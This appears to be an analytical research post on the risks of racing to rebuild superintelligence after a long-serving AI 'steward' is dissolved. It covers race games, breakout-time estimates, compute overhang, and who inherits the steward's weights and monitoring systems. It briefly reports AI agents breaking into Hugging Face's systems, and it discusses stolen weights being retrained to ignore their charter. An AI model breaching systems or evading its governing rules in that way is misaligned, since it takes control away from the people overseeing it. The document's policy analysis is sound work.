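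Suppose two blocs are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is 0.1, the lowest value Roussel and colleagues plot. If both blocs think losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), the formulas give the payoffs below, with bloc A's payoff first in each cell.

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

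This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 0.28.

Now let the two blocs fear losing control more, at C = 3, and leave everything else alone.

| C = 3 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
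| **A races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

If the other bloc pauses, racing now brings A only 0.33, so A prefers to pause too. If the other bloc races, A still loses less by racing. This is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, both pausing or both racing.

With these inputs the change comes when C passes about 1.6. Above roughly 8.9, pausing is best even if the other bloc races, because a bloc that joins the race makes a disaster more likely and the extra chance of winning doesn't make up for it. Roussel and colleagues call the three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The thresholds move when other beliefs change:

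| What the blocs believe | C above which pausing is best if the other pauses | C above which pausing is best regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Technological uncertainty is twice as high | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 2 percent risk instead of 15 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Two of these changes matter directly after a steward is dissolved. Defences that limit what a winner can do make restraint easier, but knowing that superintelligence is possible probably makes it harder, because there is less uncertainty to discourage a sprint. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the same work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts superintelligence with the race for the atomic bomb, which had a clear finish line. The finish line for superintelligence would be clearer once a steward had existed.

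As the last row of the table shows, better safety methods make a race less deadly but somewhat more likely. Suppose researchers use the steward's protected decades to cut the danger of a hurried project from 15 percent to 2 percent. At C = 3, this turns a stag hunt between the blocs into a prisoner's dilemma, though the gain from racing against a bloc that pauses is tiny. If the methods were so good that hurrying added no risk, there would be little reason to worry about losing control, although one bloc could still dominate the others.

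A gap between the blocs creates a different problem. If C stays at 3 but one bloc starts with a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, that bloc has an 88 percent chance of winning when both pause. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. If the leader pauses, the laggard gets a slightly higher payoff from racing (0.15) than from pausing (0.12). Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. It would be a plausible danger if one bloc came out of the steward's era with most of the engineers and another felt its only chance was to cut corners.

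### What a pause leaves out

In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, only more slowly and safely, so each gets 0.50. This feature matters more after dissolution than it does now. Under a lasting ban, however, nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and each bloc gets whatever it thinks ordinary life without one is worth.

In a small extension of the model, one bloc builds and the other never does. The builder is certain to win, so its payoff is 0.85 minus 0.15 times C, which is 0.70 when C is 1 and 0.40 when C is 3. A bloc keeps the ban only if it values life under the ban more than that, so a bloc that values it at 0.6 would keep the ban at C = 3 and break it at C = 1. Prosperity would raise that value, while resentment of the other blocs, or services that stopped when the steward did, would lower it.

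Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. Each state in their model chooses once, whereas real states would watch one another and change course. The researchers expect that more players would make a pause harder to keep. The race in the model stops when one state wins, although a loser might carry on. The model also treats C as fixed and does not cover two states that disagree about it, as states in the invented case normally would.

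### What the blocs would believe about the danger

The outcome then depends on how the blocs judge C, and the steward's own record would shape that judgement. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven explains that uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a missile, threatens its developer as much as the rival. People who had worked with a superintelligence for thirty years would understand its power far better than anyone does today, but they might also have seen it behave well the whole time. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI, or making it pursue the goals people intend, could make governments complacent. They compare this with nuclear weapons, where the lack of a nuclear war so far has led states to act as if deterrence will always work.

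Why the steward was dissolved may therefore matter more than how. If the member states ended the mandate because the steward had begun to frighten them, all three blocs would probably put C high, at least for a while. If they ended it because they wanted to govern themselves, they might remember the steward as capable and reliable and want one of their own, which would make a new race more likely.

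Katzke and Futerman argue that states should fear the race whatever they conclude about alignment. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a state that loses control of it loses control of something stronger than every army. The fast jump in capability that would produce this advantage also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. A rival that expects the advantage to put it under another state's power may attack before the project is finished. Even a successful project gives the few people who control the AI enormous power over their own country.

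Thirty years of stewardship would probably make the threat of attack over superintelligence more credible. Rendall and colleagues think that states today might not go to war over it, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. People who had lived under a steward could not dismiss it that way. The danger of concentrated power may also matter more to voters who had just dissolved one superintelligent ruler, and they might object strongly to their own government building another.

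Katzke and Futerman's paper includes a counterexample in which a state has reason to race. Suppose the state thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that its rival has a 20 percent chance of building one if it holds back. If it considers domination by the rival as bad as extinction, it will accept the 10 percent risk of losing control to avoid the 20 percent risk of losing to the rival. This choice is rational given its beliefs and values, and it gives the rival good reason to fear the state. They reply that both states would still prefer that neither built a superintelligence, so each has reason to stop if it can trust the other.

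### How much trust is enough

In a stag hunt, a bloc should hold back if it thinks the others are likely enough to do the same. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This is why they say verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

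The threshold is higher under the payoffs that Roussel and colleagues' formulas give at C = 3, where a bloc needs to think the other at least 48 percent likely to pause before pausing itself. It rises again with three blocs. If one defector would do as much damage as two, and the other blocs decide independently, each of them must be about 69 percent likely to pause. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, that figure would be 33 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the payoffs, and nobody knows which set is closer to the truth.

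*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* reports a result by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold to a slower pace. This is indirect evidence about blocs, since firms have shareholders and no armies, but it fits the idea that whether restraint lasts depends on both fear of disaster and how visible rivals' capabilities are.

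*Against racing to AGI (2025)* uses a simple picture in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level that safety research can handle. Suppressing capability while that research continues could leave a comfortable margin at dissolution. A race would shrink the margin because capability would rise faster and researchers would have less time to study AI at each level of capability. But if the blocs know how wide the margin is, they may decide that they can safely race for a while.

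### A race among three blocs

Those games show whether a race starts, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how dangerous a race becomes once several teams are in it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

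A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if another team succeeds. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 2, the gap between the most and least capable possible teams matters twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

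If none of the three blocs in the invented case, with μ = 2 and enmity 1, knows any bloc's capability, including its own, all three choose the same safety level, s, and each wins one time in three. If one bloc lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/2, because μ is 2. Winning instead of losing to another bloc is worth s, so the bloc gains d × s/2. It also loses d/3, because a disaster becomes slightly more likely in the third of cases where it would have won anyway. Blocs stop cutting safety when s/2 equals 1/3, which gives a safety level of two thirds and a disaster one time in three.

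The formulas for other assumptions give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each bloc knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocs, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| Two of the blocs merge, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1) | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The percentages are too abstract to be forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative. Lower enmity and fewer teams make the race safer here, although Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Knowledge is harmful because a bloc that knows it is weak gambles by cutting its precautions, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

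This conflicts with the lesson of the stag hunt. Openness helps before a race, because each bloc wants to see that the others are holding back, but it makes a race more dangerous once one has started. If all three blocs received the steward's monitoring records, the records would support a ban while it lasted, but when it broke they would show each bloc exactly how far ahead or behind it was. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

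Their model also assumes that every team is trying to win. Teams cannot stay out of the race, all feel the same enmity, and each chooses its safety level once, so the model cannot predict whether the blocs would start racing.

### After a forced shutdown

The debate about pivotal acts suggests how enmity could restart a race. Critch, who proposed the AI immune system, also argued in 2022 that AI companies should not plan to shut down all rival projects by force, partly because the plan would frighten other companies and governments. One commenter replied that if a company melted the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy. Unless the company's AI could defeat all their armies, the commenter argued, countries would destroy the company, rebuild the chip factories and resume AI development in a more combative climate that encouraged racing.

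Another participant replied that in that case melting the chips would not count as a pivotal act, since the act has to include some way to stop people from making new ones. They suggested AI-written propaganda, which might avoid provoking governments, or tiny machines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, though they meant neither idea to be realistic. The commenter answered that however the machines identified GPUs, people would find ways around it. On this view, any act that worked would require the company to become a world government.

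Others in the discussion argued about whether governments could do the job instead. A sceptic pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though its danger is easier to understand and it is less profitable. Someone else thought the comparison was weak because an AI that could overthrow a government threatens governments themselves. About a year later, the sceptic admitted that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work than he had expected, though they were still nowhere near a ban.

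Most of this exchange concerns an attack, but the invented case ends with a vote. No one has been defeated, the factories are standing, and the end of the mandate alone gives nobody a reason for revenge. That suggests less enmity and, in the race model, much less danger. How the steward took power could affect the race as much as how it lost power. If one bloc had imposed the steward on the others, the case would be closer to the commenter's scenario, because the other two would have a grievance and a strong wish never to be second again.

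### The training pauses of 2026

Companies have recently stopped and restarted AI training, though these pauses may be only limited evidence of what happens when a restriction ends. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

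The August restart is weak evidence that races resume when a restriction ends. OpenAI imposed the pause on itself and intended to end it, so a restart was expected whether or not any competitor was racing. No outside authority enforced the pause, and competitors had no duty to join it. OpenAI was deciding when it had enough safeguards to resume normal business, while each bloc in the invented case would have to decide whether to break a norm that had held for thirty years.

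The pauses are also weak evidence for restraint. They show that a company under heavy commercial pressure will stop when it worries about controlling its own systems, which is roughly how a player with a high C behaves in the models. But a fortnight's delay is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than leaving superintelligence to its rivals for ever would be for a bloc. OpenAI also kept its engineers, code and chips throughout, so it could resume almost as soon as it chose to, whereas a bloc coming out of a long ban might have to replace all three.

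## How quickly rivals could rebuild

If a bloc decides to race after the steward is dissolved, its breakout time is how long it needs to match the steward's capabilities. Arms-control analysts use the same term for the time a country would need to make enough nuclear material for one bomb. They can estimate that fairly well because physicists know how much uranium or plutonium a bomb takes. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence takes, so calculating breakout time for AI is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter and by how much.

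### What a bloc would need

Today a large training run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Its length depends on how many arithmetic operations it needs, how many chips the bloc has and how fast each chip works:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed. Preparation takes up the rest of the breakout time, and some of it can overlap, since engineers can write code while builders connect a data centre to the grid.

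Chips are probably the hardest input to replace from nothing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the logic dies (the parts that do the arithmetic) for all AI chips, though he called the figure speculative. If those factories are still running after the steward is dissolved, the blocs that host them can keep adding chips while the others have only the chips they already hold. If the steward closed them, every bloc would have to revive an industry in which a single advanced factory takes years to build.

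Electricity is a smaller obstacle. According to Scher, one H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so 10,000 of them need as much as a small town. Most large countries could supply that, but a bloc whose grid the steward used to run might spend its first months just maintaining basic electricity service.

Few people know how to train the largest models. Scher counts 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and perhaps 100,000 people if he includes hardware firms and others further from the frontier. Thirty years into the ban, most people who had worked on large training runs would have retired, and their students would know the subject only from books and small experiments. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman (2023) thinks a lab would do better at a run of 10^28 operations if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he doesn't know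 how much better.

Data is probably less of a problem, because the text that companies train on today would still exist, along with text from the thirty years of stewardship. The steward's own answers could be especially valuable, because developers can train a model to imitate the output of a stronger one, a shortcut known as distillation, and every ministry would have archives full of those answers.

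A bloc with a leaked copy of the steward's *weights*, the numbers that a training run produces, could skip most of this work. It would need only enough chips to run them, and its breakout time could be a matter of days. The calculation below assumes that no bloc has the weights.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that training a superintelligence takes 10^27 operations and that a bloc has 10,000 chips, each delivering 10^15 operations a second. Together the chips perform 10^19 operations a second, so the training run takes 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. With methods ten times more efficient, the run takes about 116 days. If the bloc also has ten times as many chips, the run takes about 12 days.

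The assumed 10^27 operations are fifty times the GPT-4 estimate that Stein-Perlman cites. A superintelligence might need a thousand times as many as assumed, which would turn the 12 days into 32 years, or it might need far fewer. Chips also rarely reach their top speed during training, which could easily double or triple these times. Money is less of a barrier than time. Scher puts the price of eight H100s at $200,000 to $300,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $250 million to $375 million, which many governments could afford.

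Any tenfold improvement in methods would come gradually as people worked on them after dissolution, so a bloc with few chips might finish sooner by waiting for better methods than by starting a three-year run at once. The table gives the quickest plan for a bloc with 10,000 chips, assuming that methods improve smoothly and that the bloc cannot change methods mid-run.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Best time to wait | Training run | Total |
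|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 38 months | 38 months |
| 3 times | 14 months | 11 months | 25 months |
| 16 times | 9 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3 months | 10 months |

The rates in the table come from studies of how quickly the computing needed for a given level of capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who found a threefold fall each year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses an older figure for image-recognition models, a fall of about 2.5 times (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year.

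The MIRI post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on a capability index. It tracks how the computation used by the smallest training run to reach each capability level fell over time. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures measure *catch-up* progress, or how quickly developers learn to match existing capabilities with less computation. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

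After dissolution the blocs would also be catching up, since the steward had already reached the level they wanted. But the developers in MIRI's data could study one another's products and tune their models to well-known tests. After a long ban, the blocs would have no recent products to study except the steward's output. Progress in methods also depends on chips, because researchers need them for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence and estimates that methods have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. That rate came from the whole industry's experiments, and a bloc with 10,000 chips could run only a small share of them, so even a threefold yearly gain may be too high an estimate for it.

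Better methods help most where chips are scarce. A bloc with 100,000 chips would need 116 days for its first run without any improvement. If methods improve by a factor of 3 or 16 a year, it would finish soonest by starting at once. At a factor of 60, waiting for better methods would save about three days. A bloc with 10,000 chips would take ten times as long as the larger bloc without progress, but less than three times as long at the fastest rate. Rapid progress would let small states and perhaps companies enter a race otherwise open only to the blocs.

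### Whether a ban stores up a jump

*Overhang* is unused computing power or knowledge that would allow a sudden jump in AI capability once a restriction ends. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the usual worry using the example of a six-month pause in training. Chipmakers keep improving their chips during the pause, and when it ends every company rushes to use six months of progress at once. AI capability then rises in one large step instead of several small ones that developers could have tested and corrected.

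In a scenario from the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A lab that starts a year late can then follow the same development path with an eighth of its chips, rather than the half it would have needed a year earlier. It can use the rest to go faster or to work on safety.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives much larger numbers. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to stop improving AI software from about 2030 while they keep building data centres. Forethought reads the plan as giving the world about 100 times more computing power by 2033 and 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an *intelligence explosion*, in which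 AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal broke down, the explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would have lasted a year might last a day. Plan A would also let companies keep publishing new algorithms, while an international body decided which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once.

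A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps must happen one after another. More chips won't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result, and compressing a year into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such delay at the first attempt. That is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but a speed-up much smaller than 600 could still leave other countries too little time to react.

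According to Stein-Perlman, a restriction leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or people evade it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If they instead resume at the old rate, a five-year pause delays them by five years. He thinks the truth is somewhere between full catch-up and none, but doesn't know where.

Historical evidence favours a slow resumption. Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examines several hundred graphs of technical progress for overhang, meaning rapid catching up after an outside interruption. The closest example was the land speed record. War stopped attempts in 1939, engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car began two years of very fast progress that still fell a little short of the old trend. Heninger suggests that overhang is rare because bans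 tend to last or be replaced by other strict rules, investors and students lose interest in a forbidden field, and the makers of its inputs lose a customer.

Heninger's comparison is weakest for a steward that people switch off. Most bans end gradually, but here enforcement would stop everywhere on one day. Blocs that fear one another also wouldn't wait for investors' enthusiasm to return. Heninger notes that somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier if the record had mattered more. A reader of his survey at AI Impacts argued that AI is also an exception because progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

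That depends on whether chips keep getting cheaper. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, points out that a pause would reduce spending on chips, factories, research and infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. Its author expects a sharp jump only if the pause holds back a single input while everything else goes on as before. A steward could bring about either situation through its choice of what to ban.

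### What the steward allowed

Banning only large training runs leaves rivals the most to rebuild with. If running AI stays legal, as in the invented case, companies have good reason to keep buying chips for ordinary services, and any bloc can use those chips for training on the day enforcement stops. A steward could also cap the number of chips, restrict research into better methods, or do both. The table applies the earlier example to each policy, assuming that thirty years without a cap would give a bloc 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 and that unrestricted research would make methods ten times better.

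| What the steward restricted | Chips at dissolution | Methods at dissolution | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 100,000 | 10 times better | 12 days |
| Training runs and chips | 10,000 | 10 times better | 116 days |
| Training runs and research | 100,000 | No better | 116 days |
| All three | 10,000 | No better | 3.2 years |

The tenfold gains are modest for thirty years, so the gaps between the policies could be far wider. The two middle rows also differ in how hard it would be for the bloc to speed up. A bloc that lacks chips has to build or buy more, which takes time and which others may notice, while a bloc that lacks good methods might improve greatly through one clever team or one stolen document.

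Scher argues in his talk that if governments stop only the growth in computing power or only the research, progress continues through the other. MIRI's draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore limits both, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. If *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is right that progress in methods depends on experiments, a cap on chips would slow research a little even without a separate ban.

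A limit on computing power could also speed up rebuilding once it ended. In a discussion of Stein-Perlman's essay, a commenter argued that developers with plenty of chips have neglected efficiency, and that a limit would make them look for fundamentally better methods. Some of those methods would work just as well at large scale, so the same chips would do more after the limit than they would have done without it. Stein-Perlman was sceptical because he couldn't see why companies would have ignored such gains until then. Nobody has tested this with a limit that lasted decades.

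Forethought considers the same choice for Plan A and leans towards holding back hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments can later relax a cap on chips, but reversing a huge build-up would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories. There are also reasons to restrict software first, because it leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and developers may find it safer to improve AI by adding chips than by adopting methods they understand less well. The case for capping chips first is stronger if people may one day dissolve the steward. A large stock of chips does little harm while the steward is watching all of them, but it becomes dangerous after dissolution, because the people who would have to give up the chips will have come to depend on them.

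Automated research could invalidate all four rows of the table. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems that fully automate AI research could improve software fast enough for progress to accelerate on the same hardware. If the steward had allowed such systems for other kinds of science, a bloc could put them to work on AI the day after dissolution, and the lack of experienced engineers would matter much less. The steward would probably have to forbid these systems, or at least their use on AI research, to keep breakout times long.

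### Long breakout times and equal ones

If breakout takes years, the other blocs have time to notice an attempt and respond. Suppose one bloc starts in secret and the others find out after six months. If its run takes 3.2 years, they have 2.7 years left to demand inspections, impose sanctions or destroy the site. If the run takes 116 days, the bloc finishes about two months before the others find out.

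Equal breakout times are a more doubtful advantage. They might calm the strongest bloc, since no bloc could count on an easy win. But if all three need the same time, a bloc that starts in secret finishes six months ahead of any that starts when it finds out. If one bloc is much faster, a slower one gains little by starting, because the fast bloc can wait until it sees the slower one begin and still finish first. The fast bloc has no similar reason to hold back.

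*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to stop improving AI, in which the country that is behind could catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. That country starts six months behind, and both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If it secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to draw level. It takes longer than six because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. After a year of the pause, drawing level takes 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because computing power has built up even though the gap between their AI systems looks the same.

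A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to break out at the start of the ban, and 1.2 months after two years. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are exactly level and any lead is decisive, Gan finds that no amount of monitoring can deter a secret attempt. If only a lead of about twelve months is decisive, an agreement can hold for about a year. These results depend on illustrative inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and on Gan's own assumptions, and they don't extend to thirty years, in which sixty doublings would multiply computing power by about a billion billion. But the results suggest that without a cap on chips, breakout times get shorter for as long as the ban lasts.

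The debate about nuclear disarmament raised most of these questions decades ago. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries that gave up their weapons would still know how to make them, and that only universal brain surgery could erase that knowledge. The danger of war would depend on how a race to rearm would go. If a small lead would win it, each side would have reason to start rearming at the first sign of trouble, but both could wait if the slower side could still catch up or defend itself.

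Schelling was more pessimistic in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected perhaps a dozen countries to keep plans for rebuilding their weapons at very short notice, and to have targets ready for pre-emptive strikes on one another's nuclear facilities. In such a world, he wrote, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". A world that had dissolved its steward could be similar, with each bloc keeping a list of data centres to convert and a list of foreign data centres to bomb. Even a minor dispute, such as one over fishing rights, might then lead blocs to start converting their own data centres and bombing their rivals'.

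Jonathan Schell, a writer on nuclear war, had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that countries could abolish their nuclear weapons and still deter one another, because any country that cheated would know that its victims could rebuild within weeks. Under this "weaponless deterrence", retaliation would come more slowly than from missiles on alert, giving leaders time to think.

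The political scientist Charles Glaser disagreed, arguing in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that the safety of a disarmed world depends on good relations between the major powers. If relations are good, nuclear weapons pose little danger anyway, and if they turn bad, countries will rush to rearm just when a race is most likely to lead to war. Schell's factories would also have to survive an attack to work as a deterrent, so countries would have reason to hide and protect them, and their neighbours might take that for rearmament. Similarly, if a bloc moved its chips underground after the steward was dissolved and called it a precaution, its rivals might think it was preparing to rebuild.

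AI differs from nuclear weapons mostly in ways that make rebuilding harder to control. A country needs fresh uranium or plutonium for every bomb, whereas anyone with the weights of a superintelligence can copy it onto as many suitable chips as they have. Rebuilding may also be easier to hide. However, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a discussion of Plan A, puts about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare, and says a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. Scher agrees that large sites are easy to find but isn't sure about small ones. Small sites will matter more each year if training methods improve. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe new methods that let developers spread a training run over several sites, and *Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility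 of a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer catch a forbidden run.

Retaliation against an attempt is also less attractive than it was in Schell's scheme. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each put new data centres where the other could destroy them, so that neither could gain from breaking the deal. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, and both countries would also have to destroy factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. The country that cheated might already have copied its weights elsewhere, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild.

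The largest difference from Schell's case is that a bloc that comes second might be unable to catch up. In his case, the victims of cheating could still rebuild after they discovered it, because a country with the first few bombs could not easily stop every factory and laboratory elsewhere. A bloc with the first new superintelligence might be able to stop every rival project, since that was the steward's job, and its rivals could not retaliate with half-trained models. In the hypothetical case, though, governments kept their armies, and some of those armies may still have nuclear weapons. A losing bloc could threaten to use them before the winner's AI was ready, which might deter a race or turn it into a war.

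## Who inherits the steward's machines, knowledge and services

The *inheritance* is everything the steward leaves behind at dissolution, from data centres to medical records. A bloc that seizes the steward's machines or files has less to rebuild, so its breakout time is shorter. The charter in the invented case could name an owner for each item in advance. If it doesn't, each item will probably go to the state whose territory it is in, or to whoever reaches it first.

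### What there is to inherit

The table lists the inheritance in the invented case, in which the steward also has robots that do repairs and inspections in every bloc.

| Item | Can people copy, divide or destroy it? | Who physically holds it at dissolution | What the first to seize it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | They can divide or destroy the sites, but copying one takes years | The states where the buildings stand | Chips for a training run or for running a copy of the steward |
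| Monitoring and enforcement systems | They can copy the software and destroy the sensors; dividing the sensors creates blind spots | Host states have the ground stations, and the steward's operators have the software | A view of every rival's data centres and a chance to hide its own |
| Robots | They can divide or destroy them, and copy them only with working factories | The states where the robots happen to be | Labour for building data centres, and perhaps a small army |
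| The steward's weights | They can copy them easily, but can destroy only the copies they know about; a fraction of the file is useless | The operators of each site that runs the steward | A superintelligence without a training run |
| Scientific and weapons knowledge | They can copy it and wipe archives, but not memories | Laboratories, archives and the people who worked in them | New weapons, or a faster way to build a rival AI |
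| Records on people | They can copy them, divide them by country and delete known copies | The steward's data centres and the ministries that used them | Material for blackmail and a list of everyone able to build an AI |
| Running services | They can divide them where the networks allow, but cannot store them | Local companies have the equipment, while the steward had the skill | The power to cut off a neighbour's electricity |

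Equipment is easier to keep track of than information. Soldiers can guard a data centre, inspectors can count robots, and the other blocs can see when one of them takes a robot. A bloc that copies the steward's weights leaves the original in place, so the others may never find out. If the weights take up 10 terabytes (nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be) and a site's only line to the outside carries one megabyte a second, sending them out would take about 116 days. But 10 terabytes fits on one large hard drive, which a technician could carry out in a bag.

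A state may also hold something it cannot use. It could have a data centre on its territory but lack the passwords, while operators in another bloc know them and could run the site remotely. Some items, such as the weights and the chips, are valuable mainly in combination. If the states store the weights far from any site that could run them, a thief would have to steal the weights and also gain access to such a site.

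### Destroy, divide, share or hand over

Destruction works best for equipment. Inspectors from all three blocs can count chips as a machine shreds them, and a bloc that later wants replacements has to buy or make them. But the same chips may run hospital software and weather forecasts, and a bloc that hid some of its chips would end up further ahead than before. Knowledge is harder to destroy. Inspectors can wipe an archive of weapons designs, but they can't confirm that nobody copied it, and the people who worked on the weapons will remember a good deal.

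If nobody decides who inherits the steward's assets, states will in practice divide them by territory, since each already has the sites inside its borders. This works for most services, because a country can take over its own part of the grid, but it works badly for monitoring. If each bloc takes only the sensors on its own soil, it can monitor the data centres it already knew about but not those in other blocs. Division by territory also preserves any inequality created by the steward's choice of sites. If the steward put half its chips in one bloc because electricity was cheap there, that bloc starts any race with half the chips.

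Under joint custody, an item stays where it is and staff from every bloc guard it together. The weak point is that the host state's army could remove the foreign guards in an afternoon. The guards can't prevent a seizure, but they would make it public. That helps a lot at a data centre without the weights, where the other blocs would have time to respond, and much less at a site that holds the weights.

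It makes sense to hand over an item intact if it works only as a whole, as the monitoring system does. An inspectorate that receives every sensor, the register of chips and the software can immediately see what the steward saw, even if its staff don't understand all of it. The choice of recipient is critical. If one bloc received the system, it could watch its rivals while they could not watch it, and they would have good reason to attack or start racing before it could use that advantage.

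Records on people pose problems under all four choices. Doctors need the medical histories, and courts may need evidence of what the steward did. But a government could use thirty years of surveillance data to find every engineer who might build an AI, or to blackmail a rival's ministers. Returning each country's records to its own government could give an authoritarian government a better basis for a secret police than it could have built itself. The charter could require the steward to delete, before its mandate ends, any records the services don't use, but as with the weapons archives, nobody could prove that no copy remained.

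### Keeping the weights

The member states might want the steward back if its successor fails or if one bloc begins a secret training run that the others cannot stop. If they keep the weights, they can restart the steward quickly. But the weights are also the asset most worth seizing, and a thief could retrain the copy to ignore the charter.

Deleting the steward's weights prevents anyone from inheriting them only if no other copy exists. If one bloc had secretly kept a copy, it would have the world's only superintelligence, and the other blocs would have destroyed the only system that could match it. So the more the blocs distrust one another, the riskier deletion seems, even though distrust is also why they want it.

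Cryptography offers something between keeping and deleting. The states could encrypt the weights and split the key among several custodians, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two of three custodians recover a key, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and give each custodian one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the custodians get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, and therefore the key. A single point tells its owner nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems do the same with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.)

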